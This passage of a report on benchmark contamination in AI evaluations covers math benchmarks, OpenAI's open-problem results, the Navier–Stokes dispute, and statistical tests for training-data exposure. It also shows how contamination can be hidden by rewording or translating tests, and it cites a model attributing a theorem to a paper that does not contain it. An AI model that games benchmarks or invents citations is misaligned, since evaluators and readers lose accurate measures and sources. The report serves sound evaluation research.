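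| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | Off | 3, with no answer to 5 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | Off | 0 |

For every problem, at least one system produced a correct solution. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra $36. Humanize cost about $2,000, and all its answers contained major errors. The reviewers judged Humanize generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

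With only ten problems, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so the difference between nine and seven could easily be chance. The rise since June is also hard to interpret, because both the problems and the grading changed. *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two batches for this reason.

The reviewers found the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. These grades matter because readers need citations to judge which parts of a proof are new. But a citation doesn't prove that a model recalled anything. In the second batch, ChatGPT failed Problem 4 because its proof relied on a theorem equivalent to the problem. It attributed this theorem to a real paper that doesn't contain it.

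Once First Proof publishes a batch, the problems are no longer held out. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes a later test of another system on the October problems. The researchers ran the system offline and removed the contributors' statements, which would have revealed the intended answers. These precautions are enough only for models trained before the solutions came out.

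### Problems that nobody has solved

An open problem has no known solution to leak, whereas at least one person already has the solution to an unpublished problem and might reveal it. Epoch AI has built a test from open conjectures written in Lean, in which a model has to prove each conjecture or its negation. Epoch AI points out that a model can't solve an open problem by memorising an exact result, but its solution may not contain significant new ideas.

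Open problems are less useful than First Proof's problems for measuring what a model can't do. First Proof's contributors know that a short proof exists, so a system that finds none has missed one. An open problem may need a thousand-page proof or have no proof at all, so we learn little when a model fails to solve it.

A problem listed as open may also have a published solution already. Thomas Bloom maintains a public list of the many problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but GPT-5 had found existing papers with the solutions. Bloom explained that he lists a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution.

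Finding a forgotten paper is useful to mathematicians, but it doesn't show that a model can find a proof itself. The mistake in 2025 was easy to correct because there were papers to point to. A model that recalled an obscure proof from its training corpus might write it out without mentioning a source, as the systems did with much of Schwartz's argument. Evaluators therefore need to search the literature again after a model succeeds, when they can look for the main steps of its proof as well as the question, which an older author may have worded very differently.

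### OpenAI's 372 problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by an internal model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, summarised the release:

- OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 are about 9% of the total;
- 63% of the 372 are fully solved, and for another 27% the model solved special cases;
- 42%, or about 156, have a complete Lean proof;
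- 21% of the results are counterexamples.

According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This left less room for human help than in OpenAI's work on the first batch of First Proof.

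When a result has no Lean proof, readers have to check it for mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day of releasing them. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on that paper. Leech and colleagues counted 14 more that needed repairs, which they consider normal in research mathematics. When they wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

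A Lean proof of the right statement settles whether a result is correct, but the result could still be a rediscovery. If a share q of the problems on OpenAI's list already had forgotten solutions, and the model succeeded on a share s of the whole list, then at most q/s of its successes could be recalled. It would reach that maximum by recalling every forgotten solution. With s = 9.3%, the maximum is about 11% if one problem in 100 had a forgotten solution, and 54% if five in 100 did. Errors in the list therefore matter more when the success rate is low.

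It is very unlikely that a solution to one of the best-known problems was published and then forgotten. The release includes a solution to Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because they couldn't define the whole numbers within the fractions with a suitable kind of formula. The model's proof doesn't need such a definition. Many specialists had looked for a solution for decades and would almost certainly have noticed one in print.

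Even a famous result may depend heavily on existing methods. The model also proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from any strip of constant width within the region where they could lie. Although the proof goes far beyond recalling a solution, Leech and colleagues suggest that its originality may be modest. It introduces a new sieve, a kind of tool for counting primes, but its stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible.

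The release contains little evidence about how the model found its proofs. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Leech and colleagues object to calling such summaries "reasoning traces". Readers can't tell from a summary whether the steps in it produced the proof.

Credit had already been a problem in August, when OpenAI released ten earlier results. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that mathematicians had complained about the academic rigour of those results.

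### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof, and the proof assistant Lean checked it.

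Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. The two sides' accounts, given by OpenAI and in Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, agree on much of the timing.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge prove blowup with a smooth outside force for the Euler equations, which leave out friction within the fluid |
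| 28 August | OpenAI starts training the internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumours that two Millennium Prize problems have been solved, and sets its agents to work on all the open ones |
| 3 September | Buckmaster hears through Alpöge that word of their progress has reached OpenAI |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents finish their Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | OpenAI and Buckmaster discuss how to announce the results |

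Buckmaster says the word "forced" was a red flag when OpenAI told him about its proof, because Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the strategy of using an outside force and he knew of almost nobody else who was pursuing it. He had put drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. He says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on these sessions and got no answer. He says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used his data and isn't accusing anyone.

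OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It later realised that the rumour behind its effort had been about them. It recognises their priority on the forced Euler equations and says that the proofs differ significantly. It can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely. It also says that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. If so, any drafts that reached the model would date from before the breakthrough in August.

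OpenAI's choice of a forced problem is weak evidence of a leak. The official prize problem has four versions, two of which allow an outside force, and OpenAI says it gave different groups of agents different versions. Its agents also proved blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force. Buckmaster and Alpöge had not claimed that result, so the agents can't have copied the whole proof from the pair's drafts. But they could still have taken useful ideas from a draft.

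Both teams used published ideas, and Quanta Magazine reports that they relied heavily on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they didn't need Buckmaster's drafts to learn about the strategy. The proof is strong evidence that the system could complete a very difficult argument, but not that it would have found the strategy on its own.

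OpenAI said that a rumour prompted the whole effort. A rumour that someone has solved a problem suggests that the problem is within reach, and may hint at which version to try. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that rumours can now set off massive AI efforts before the original researchers have finished, which gives researchers a reason to stop sharing promising ideas.

A search of the literature can't find ideas that reached a developer through rumours or users' prompts. First Proof limits this risk by asking contributors not to discuss their problems with AI systems, but Buckmaster and Alpöge were using several such systems in their research. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation, which would need OpenAI's record of the user data in its training corpus, the instructions staff gave the agents, and the 2.7 million messages the agents sent while working on the proof.

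## Detecting from a model's behaviour that it has seen a test

Outsiders usually can't inspect a developer's training records, but they can query the finished model. Training on a text often leaves traces. The model may be able to continue the text. It may also assign the text a higher probability than similar texts, or assign a higher probability to the original order of its parts than to other orders. Outsiders can look for these traces with four kinds of test.

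| Test | What the model gets | What the evaluator measures | Sign of exposure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | The beginning of a problem | How often the model supplies the exact ending | Many more exact endings than for problems newer than the model | Misses problems that the model has seen but can't recite |
| Order | A benchmark in its published order and in shuffled orders | How probable the model finds each order | The published order beats nearly all the others | Misses problems that the model saw in a different order |
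| Membership inference | One text | How predictable the model finds it | The text is more predictable than comparable unseen texts | Comparable unseen texts are hard to find |
| CoDeC | Each problem alone, then after another from the same benchmark | How often the extra problem lowers the model's confidence | Confidence falls for more than 80% of problems | Can't distinguish a benchmark from very similar text |

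The last three tests require the probabilities that a model assigns to a text. Anyone can compute these for a model with public weights, but many commercial services don't report them.

### Completing a problem from its beginning

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models the beginnings of problems from MATH-500, a subset of MATH. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B produced the rest of the problem, "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?", and the correct answer, 7. Meta's Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size, continued with a different problem.

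The table shows how often two models supplied the exact ending when they got the first 60% of each problem.

| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

The problems from 2025 serve as a control because they are newer than the Qwen2.5 models. If Qwen were just good at guessing how mathematics problems end, it would have completed some of these too. Evaluators need this control because some endings are easy to guess. Both models completed 5% of the LiveMathBench problems when given 80% of each one. The gap between 54.6% on MATH-500 and zero on the 2025 problems is far too large for guessing to explain, so Qwen must have seen many of the MATH-500 problems.

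This helped to explain an odd result about reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Other researchers had found that Qwen's scores on MATH-500 rose even when the rewards were random, while Llama gained little or nothing. Wu and colleagues reproduced this and then repeated the training on randomly generated arithmetic problems. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen's results on these problems, random rewards brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. They concluded that random rewards had mainly helped Qwen to retrieve memorised answers. Part of the gain on MATH-500 also came from Qwen learning to handle prompts in a chat format, on which it had scored poorly at first.

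They also explain how random rewards could have this effect. The training method pushes a token's probability back when it moves more than 20% from its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so the pushes in both directions roughly cancel out. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the method never pushes this token down. As a result, tokens that are already likely tend to become more likely.

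But this would strengthen any answer to which the model already assigns a high probability, whether it memorised the answer or can reliably work it out. Qwen assigned much lower probabilities to its answers to the arithmetic problems, many of which end in long decimals. The comparison therefore doesn't fully separate memory from ability, and new competition problems as easy for Qwen as those in MATH-500 would have been a better control. Either way, a higher score on MATH-500 is not good evidence that random rewards improve reasoning.

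### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

A model may recall material only after several attempts to prompt it. For its audit of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, OpenAI therefore had GPT-5 question three other models about each of the benchmark's 500 tasks. In each task, a model has to fix a described fault in a public Python program. GPT-5 had the description, the tests and the reference fix, and 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce them. One judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply contained, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the examples the company published.

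- Gemini 3 Flash got only a task's ID. It reproduced the reference fix, a change to two patterns for valid usernames, with the correct line numbers.
- GPT-5.2 got a task's ID and part of the description, which mentioned a missing username. It supplied the exact condition that the fix adds, which also covers a missing password.
- Claude Opus 4.5 got a task's ID and a short summary of the issue. It named the right file and function, and quoted a comment and the four lines of code below it.

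Gemini's reply is close to conclusive, because nobody could work out line numbers from an ID. GPT-5.2's reply is less exact than OpenAI suggests. The two new lines match, but the model put them too early in the function, where they could lock out users of a website that identifies people by email address. Claude quoted code that the fix deletes. Earlier public versions of Astropy, an astronomy library, contained that code, so the quotation shows that Claude had seen the library but not necessarily the fix.

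OpenAI found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark, where no model reproduced a complete fix.

### Comparing the published order with shuffled ones

A model can recite a problem only if it has memorised it well. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister et al., 2023) describes a test for weaker traces of training on a benchmark. If a benchmark's creators shuffled its questions before publishing them, every order was equally likely. Nothing would then lead a model that has never seen the file to assign the published order a higher probability than other orders, but a model trained on the file may do so because it has learned which question follows which.

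The evaluator joins the questions into one long text and computes how probable the model finds it, then does the same for m random shuffles. Let b be the number of shuffles that the model finds more probable than the published order. If the model hasn't seen the file, the published order is just one more random order, so it is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 ranks. The probability that b or fewer shuffles beat it is therefore

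p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

With 99 shuffles, there are 100 possible ranks. If the published order beats all the shuffles, b = 0 and p = 1/100. If four shuffles beat it, p = 5/100. Whatever else is in the corpus, an evaluator who reports exposure only when p is at most 0.01 will be wrong about at most 1% of the models that haven't seen the file.

With m shuffles, p cannot be smaller than 1/(m + 1), so stronger evidence requires many more shuffles. Oren and colleagues avoid this by dividing the benchmark into blocks, usually 50. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. This can give very small values of p after a few dozen shuffles, although the guarantee is only approximate.

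To see how sensitive the test is, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a corpus containing planted benchmarks. The test missed all three benchmarks that appeared only once. It began to detect benchmarks reliably at about four copies, and at ten copies p was below 10⁻¹⁰.

They tested five public models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of exposure. The lowest p-value, 0.001, was for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. In about 40 independent tests, chance would produce at least one p-value this low roughly 4% of the time, so the result is only suggestive.

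The test gives false alarms if the published order isn't random, for example because similar questions are next to each other. Oren and colleagues suspected this in at least 14 of the 57 subject files of MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, because the test flagged them even for models that could not have seen them. The test also misses exposure if the developer shuffled the questions before training on them.

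### Scoring individual texts

*Membership inference* is the attempt to guess from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training corpus. The simplest method uses the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts each token on average:

L(x) = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where T is the number of tokens in the text x. A low loss suggests that the model has seen the text. But simple or repetitive texts also have a low loss, so researchers adjust for difficulty. They may subtract another model's loss on the same text, divide by the text's size after compression, or compare the text with slightly altered copies. Another method, Min-K%, averages over only the least likely tokens, because an unseen text usually contains a few words that the model finds very surprising.

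Researchers often measure a detection method by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen training text as more familiar than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five such methods on the Pythia models, whose training data is public. The AUC never exceeded 0.6 except on computer code, even for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters. One reason is that a model is typically trained on each text only about once, among billions of others. Another is that texts outside the training data share many phrases with it. On average, 39% of the seven-word sequences in unseen arXiv papers also appeared in the training data.

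A more powerful method, LiRA, requires many *reference models*. Researchers train each one on a random half of a dataset, so a given text is in the training data of some models but not others. They then check which group's loss on the text is closer to that of the model under test. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 reference models with up to a billion parameters, but under typical training conditions the AUC stayed below 0.7. When they trained one small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74, so repetition makes exposure easier to detect. Outsiders can't apply LiRA properly to a commercial model because they would need its corpus and training recipe to train comparable reference models.

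Even if a method works fairly well, many of the texts it flags will be false positives when few of the texts it checks were in training. Suppose it flags 15% of training texts and 5% of unseen ones, and an evaluator checks 10,000 texts, of which 100 were in training. It flags 15 training texts and 495 unseen ones, so 97% of the flagged texts were not in training. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's precision, the share of flagged examples that were in training, fell substantially when training examples were rare and the models were not overfitted.

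### Finding comparable unseen text

Some studies had reported much better results on large models. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that these results could come from differences between the training texts and the unseen texts. In WikiMIA, a popular dataset for testing such methods, the training texts are Wikipedia articles on events from before 2017, and the unseen texts date from 2023 or later. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the best published method detected 43.2% of the training texts. Das and colleagues wrote a program that detected 94.7% by looking only at which words each text contained, without using a language model. Checking only the dates mentioned in each article detected 52.3%.

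Programs of this kind beat the best published result on all eight datasets tested, though sometimes only narrowly. The published methods may therefore have detected a text's age rather than whether the model was trained on it.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that better datasets won't solve the problem. To know how often a method wrongly identifies a text as training data, an evaluator has to know how the model would have responded to the text if the developer had left it out of training. Outsiders can't train that model, so they have to use other unseen texts, which can differ from the suspect text in ways unrelated to training.

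Even unpublished drafts may not be comparable with the published text. If J. K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" had been just as likely as "Harry Potter", a model not trained on the books would still assign the published version a higher probability, because reviews, news reports and Wikipedia articles mention Harry Potter. Concluding that the model was trained on the books would be a serious error in a copyright case. The distinction matters less when testing whether a benchmark is contaminated, since a forum post that quotes a question and its answer can reveal the answer as easily as the original file.

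Zhang and colleagues recommend making a random choice before a benchmark is published. For example, its creators could hide a random nine-digit number in the file and later compare the probability the model assigns to it with the probabilities it assigns to 999 other random numbers. If the model has never seen the hidden number, the chance that it ranks that number first is at most 1 in 1,000. The order test uses the same reasoning, with a random order instead of a random number. Zhang and colleagues also accept a long exact recitation as evidence that the model has seen a text, because a text of that length could have continued in a huge number of other ways.

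### Testing a whole benchmark

An evaluator can also combine weak evidence from many texts. *Dataset inference* compares the average membership score of a suspect dataset with that of a dataset the model hasn't seen. Suppose the AUC for individual texts is only 0.55, and the scores in both sets follow normal distributions with the same spread. The averages are then 0.18 standard deviations apart. With 1,000 texts in each set, the standard error of this difference is √(2/1000) = 0.045 standard deviations. The difference is therefore four standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. But if the texts in one set are slightly easier to predict for some other reason, averaging over many texts makes that difference stand out just as much.

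*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) describes CoDeC, a method that doesn't need a second dataset. The evaluator measures the model's confidence on a problem, as the average log-probability per token, then measures it again with another problem from the same benchmark placed before the first. If the benchmark is new to the model, the extra problem usually helps by showing the style and format. If the model has trained on the benchmark, the extra problem adds little and may disturb a memorised sequence. The score is the percentage of problems on which confidence falls. A fall on 850 out of 1,000 problems gives a score of 85%, above the 80% that the researchers treat as a warning.

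In experiments by Zawalski and colleagues, CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.9%. However, the training datasets were parts of large training corpora, while the unseen ones were recent benchmarks, news and websites. The researchers also warn that a high score doesn't prove that a model saw the dataset itself, because training on closely related text can have the same effect.

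Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested these methods on 25 models under more realistic conditions. They compared dataset inference, CoDeC, and a version of dataset inference that generates its own comparison texts. Only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct.

On samples from the Pile, the corpus used to train Pythia, ordinary dataset inference was right in 28 of 32 cases. CoDeC was right in 16, but only because it flagged everything, including texts the developers had kept out of training. The version of dataset inference that uses generated texts was right in 12. It had only 2,000 real texts to learn from for each sample, so a simple program could easily tell its imitations from real ones.

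Dataset inference did worse on actual benchmarks. Many benchmarks have a training split, which developers may train on, and a test split for scoring. OLMo 2's developers trained it on the training split of GSM8K, but not on those of MMLU or DROP, a reading test. Dataset inference, with the test splits as the comparison, flagged all three training splits in every size of OLMo 2 tested. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that a benchmark's two splits may differ in difficulty or style, and that the method detects this difference instead of exposure. They used default settings, so careful tuning might improve the results, but an outsider testing a model with undisclosed training data wouldn't know whether the tuning had worked.

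### How exposure can stay hidden

All these methods are less sensitive when the model saw a different version of the test. Duan and colleagues changed a small fraction of the tokens in training texts, and membership inference then classified the texts as unseen, often more confidently than texts the model had never seen. A developer who trains on a reworded benchmark may therefore raise a model's score without these methods detecting it.

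Translating a test can also hide that a model has seen it. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, trained four models on Arabic translations of MMLU's test questions and then gave them the original English test. All four scored higher the more of the translations they were trained on, and Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 57.7% to 69.0%. Min-K%++, a refined version of Min-K%, detected the exposure no better than chance. Another test, which reordered the answer options and checked for memory of their original positions, gave a clear signal mainly for Llama.

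Some of the improvement may have come from extra practice with multiple-choice questions. Training on translated questions from outside the test would show how much. Abbas and colleagues propose checking whether a model chooses the same answer in English, Arabic and French. Agreement rose after exposure in three of the four models but, as the researchers acknowledge, a model that has learned the subject will also give the same answer in each language.

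Later training can also hide exposure. Duan and colleagues, like Hayes and colleagues, found texts easier to detect when the model had seen them recently, so a benchmark that appeared early in a long training run may leave only a weak trace. Developers can also train a model not to repeat certain questions, but Song, An and colleagues (2026) point out in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* that it may still respond to reworded ones.

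Song and colleagues look for hidden knowledge of a test by having several copies of a model garble a question and another copy answer it from the garbled versions alone. If the model scores higher this way than when the question is copied faithfully, they treat that as a sign of contamination. This is weak evidence, because the copies that garble the question may also help to solve it as they rewrite it, and the study used only 100 questions.

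### What a result says about exposure and recall

A positive result can be much more informative than a negative one. Suppose a test detects 30% of exposed models and wrongly flags 1% of the others, and an evaluator initially puts the probability of exposure at 50%. After a positive result, the probability rises to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.01), or 97%. After a negative result, it falls only to 0.70/(0.70 + 0.99), or 41%. The positive result is strong because the false-positive rate is low. Evaluators can establish that rate for an order test on a randomly shuffled benchmark, but usually not for ordinary membership inference.

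Proof that a model has seen a question doesn't show that it recalled the answer. Qwen had almost certainly seen the question about 2²⁴, but the answer isn't hard to work out. 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power exactly when n divides 24, and 24 has eight divisors, so leaving out 1 gives 7. Qwen may have remembered the question and still calculated the answer. So the 54.6% of problems that it could complete can't be taken as c, the share of answers recalled, in S = c + (1 − c)a. The true value of c could be lower, because Qwen may have worked out some of those answers, or higher, because it may have recalled answers to questions that it couldn't recite.

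To show that a model relied on memory, an evaluator needs evidence about the answer itself. OpenAI found such evidence when GPT-5.2 solved tasks that should have been almost impossible. The tests for one task, which involves the web framework Django, require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. The model could hardly have worked out the name from the description, so it must have remembered at least that part of the solution.

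## What an open training corpus can settle

The tests in the last section are all substitutes for looking at the training corpus. Some developers publish their corpus, so anyone can search it for a test problem. The search is hard because a corpus can contain the same problem in many forms.

### Searching for shared words

The usual method is to search for *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive words. A program lists every run of, say, 13 words in a test problem and searches the corpus for each one. Accidental matches are rare at that length. The dolphin problem has 30 words, counting "60-foot" as one, so it contains 18 such runs.

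Suppose the corpus contains this version, followed by the answer:

> A 60-foot dolphin has 16 remoras attached, each 12 inches long. A *fourth* of them swim away. What percentage of the dolphin's length is the *total* length of the rest?

Only two words differ from the original, the 13th and the 26th, which leaves unchanged runs of 12, 12 and 4 words. A search for 13-word runs therefore finds nothing. A search for eight-word runs would find this version, but would also produce more false alarms from stock phrases. It would still miss the paraphrase that begins "Sixteen foot-long remoras cling to a dolphin", which never shares more than two words in a row with the original.

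*L20-Edu-135M* (Li, 2026) describes such a search for an open model with 135 million parameters. Li rejected a training example if it shared a 13-gram with a problem from one of six benchmarks and at least 60% of the tokens also matched in the same order. Li kept about 3 million documents and rejected 23 examples for overlap, of which 11 matched ARC-Challenge, 6 HellaSwag and 6 PIQA. Li writes that the audit is "not a proof of zero contamination".

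One reason is that the program applies its 60% threshold only to texts that already share a 13-gram. It would therefore never compare the altered dolphin problem with the original, even though they match in 28 of 30 words, or 93%. The search also covered only the last 3 billion of the model's 13 billion training tokens, and the six benchmarks it checked didn't include GSM8K, on which Li also tested the model. The model solved just 24 of 1,319 GSM8K problems, so any leak there helped it little. Readers can see these gaps because Li published the thresholds and the counts.

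Results vary between benchmarks. The *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public table of corpus searches, flags 13.2% of MMLU's questions in the Pile and 28.4% in DCLM-baseline, another open corpus. It flags none from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, probably because GPQA came out after the text for both corpora was collected. A flagged question may appear without its answer, so 28.4% is not the share of answers a model could have recalled.

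### Searching for similar meaning

To find paraphrases, a program can compare embeddings, which represent meaning, instead of words. It splits the corpus into passages, computes an embedding v for each, and compares it with the test problem's embedding u:

similarity = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction. A person or another model then reads the closest passages and decides whether any of them reveals the answer. A corpus of 27 trillion tokens contains 54 billion passages of 500 tokens, so it makes sense to start with the parts that consist of questions and answers.

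This score has no natural threshold. Embeddings largely reflect a text's subject, so an article about remoras and dolphins may score higher than the problem about lampreys on a whale, even though the article wouldn't help a model answer the question and the whale problem supplies the whole method. A search by meaning is therefore good at finding a reworded question but unreliable at finding a template.

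### The reworded GPQA questions

In July 2026, a German consortium released Soofi S, a model with about 32 billion parameters, and itemised the 27 trillion tokens it had used for training. The consortium meant one dataset, QA-base, to contain only reworded questions from the training splits of 25 benchmarks, in English and German. Soon after the release, outsiders who read the dataset noticed that it also contained reworded test questions from GPQA, including GPQA-Diamond, the subset on which developers usually report scores.

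*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the mistake and explained it. GPQA has no practice questions, but its only set of questions carries the default label "train" on Hugging Face, the website that hosts it, and the program that built QA-base selected questions by their label. The same mistake affected three other benchmarks, which the consortium hadn't used to evaluate the model.

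The developers had watched the model's scores during training without noticing anything odd. In the phase that included QA-base, the GPQA-Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, or from 64 to 86 of its 198 questions, while the score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose by 18.3 percentage points. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data for that phase. Droste and colleagues later concluded that nobody could have distinguished this slow inflation from real progress by looking at the scores.

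The open data showed that the questions were in the corpus, but not how much they helped. A comparison with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, gives a rough idea. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reported that Soofi S was 9.6 points ahead on GPQA-Diamond, a result the consortium later withdrew. On MMLU-Pro, another test of academic knowledge, Soofi S is 0.2 points behind in English and 2.3 ahead in German. This suggests the leak raised the GPQA-Diamond score. However, a score on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance may explain part of the lead. To measure the effect properly, the consortium would have to repeat the last quarter of its 253,000-GPU-hour training run without the leaked questions.

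Nicolas Flores-Herr of Fraunhofer IAIS, one of the institutes involved, argues with good reason that the discovery shows the open approach working. Outsiders with access only to the model would have had to detect reworded and translated questions from its behaviour, and behavioural tests are weakest at detecting these. The Decoder also reports that the company Ellamind confirmed the model's other results on withheld test data, but Ellamind belongs to the consortium and employs two of the report's core authors, which makes the confirmation less reassuring.

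The consortium now checks each dataset against its original publication, which addresses the cause of the mistake. It also searches its training data for n-grams from the tests. This search would probably have missed many of the leaked questions, because rewording breaks up long runs of matching words and translation into German leaves hardly any.

About 1.3% of the data for the first phase of Soofi S's training comes from licensed German newspaper archives that the consortium can't republish. These archives are unlikely to contain graduate-level science questions, but outsiders can't check. Outsiders can prove that a text is in the corpus if they find it in the open part, but they would need access to the whole corpus to prove that it is absent.

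### Tracing an answer to documents

Even if a search finds a test problem in the corpus, the model may not have relied on it. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used *influence functions* to estimate which documents mattered in their study of two Cohere models, introduced at the beginning of this report. These functions estimate how much more probable the model's answer would be if a document had counted slightly more in training.

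Retraining a model for each of 5 million documents is impossible, so the researchers estimated the effect from the finished model. In simplified form,

influence = gₐᵀ H⁻¹ g_d,

where g_d describes how the weights would have to change to make document d more probable, and gₐ describes the same for the answer. H is the curvature, which measures how strongly the rest of the training data resists a change in the weights. If gₐ and g_d point in similar directions, training on the document also pushed the model towards the answer.

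For arithmetic, the influential documents mostly contained methods, and each document tended to matter less than for factual questions. This fits the idea that the model had learned its methods from many sources. But the 5 million documents were a small sample of the corpus, and the rest could have contained a worked solution to the same problem. The formula also estimates only the effect of slightly changing one document's weight, not what the model could do if it had never seen any document of that kind.

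Cohere's corpus isn't public, so outsiders can't repeat the study. They can do similar work on the OLMo models, because the developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data. In 2025 the institute released OLMoTrace, a tool that finds documents in the training data that share runs of words with a model's response. It takes seconds, but a match doesn't show that the document influenced the response. For example, a response that contains "12 × 12 = 144" will match many school texts whether or not the model did the multiplication.

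### Exposure to invented facts

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by inventing facts and choosing which ones a model sees. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o make up 100 events, with people and places that don't exist. For each event, GPT-4o wrote a structured list of facts, then news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other documents, along with questions about them. The researchers kept only the questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer without the document, then trained Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text.

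They distinguish three kinds of memorisation. In *verbatim* memorisation, the model reproduces the exact text. In *factual* memorisation, it can use the information in the text but words it differently. In *stylistic* memorisation, it picks up only the text's form, such as its layout and recurring phrases.

Training on the documents made the models better at multiple-choice questions about the events, and larger models improved more. Training on ordinary web text alone did not improve their scores. The models learned least from the structured lists of facts, even though they memorised most of these almost perfectly. Whether a model can recite a text therefore doesn't show whether it can use the facts in it, so completion tests, which measure recitation, are a poor guide to how many answers a model could draw from memory.

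When Kirchenbauer and colleagues left out all the documents on one third of the events, the models still improved on questions about those events, though slightly less than on questions about the others. The models can't have recalled facts they had never seen, but they may have learned what GPT-4o tends to invent. The researchers also suspect that the documents overlap more across events than intended. So even in an experiment designed to control exposure, a correct answer doesn't show that the model remembered the relevant fact.

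### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can also train a model only on text written before a certain date. If the model arrives at a later discovery, it can't have recalled that discovery. Telling a current model to pretend it is 1930 isn't enough. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that such prompts don't reliably remove later knowledge.

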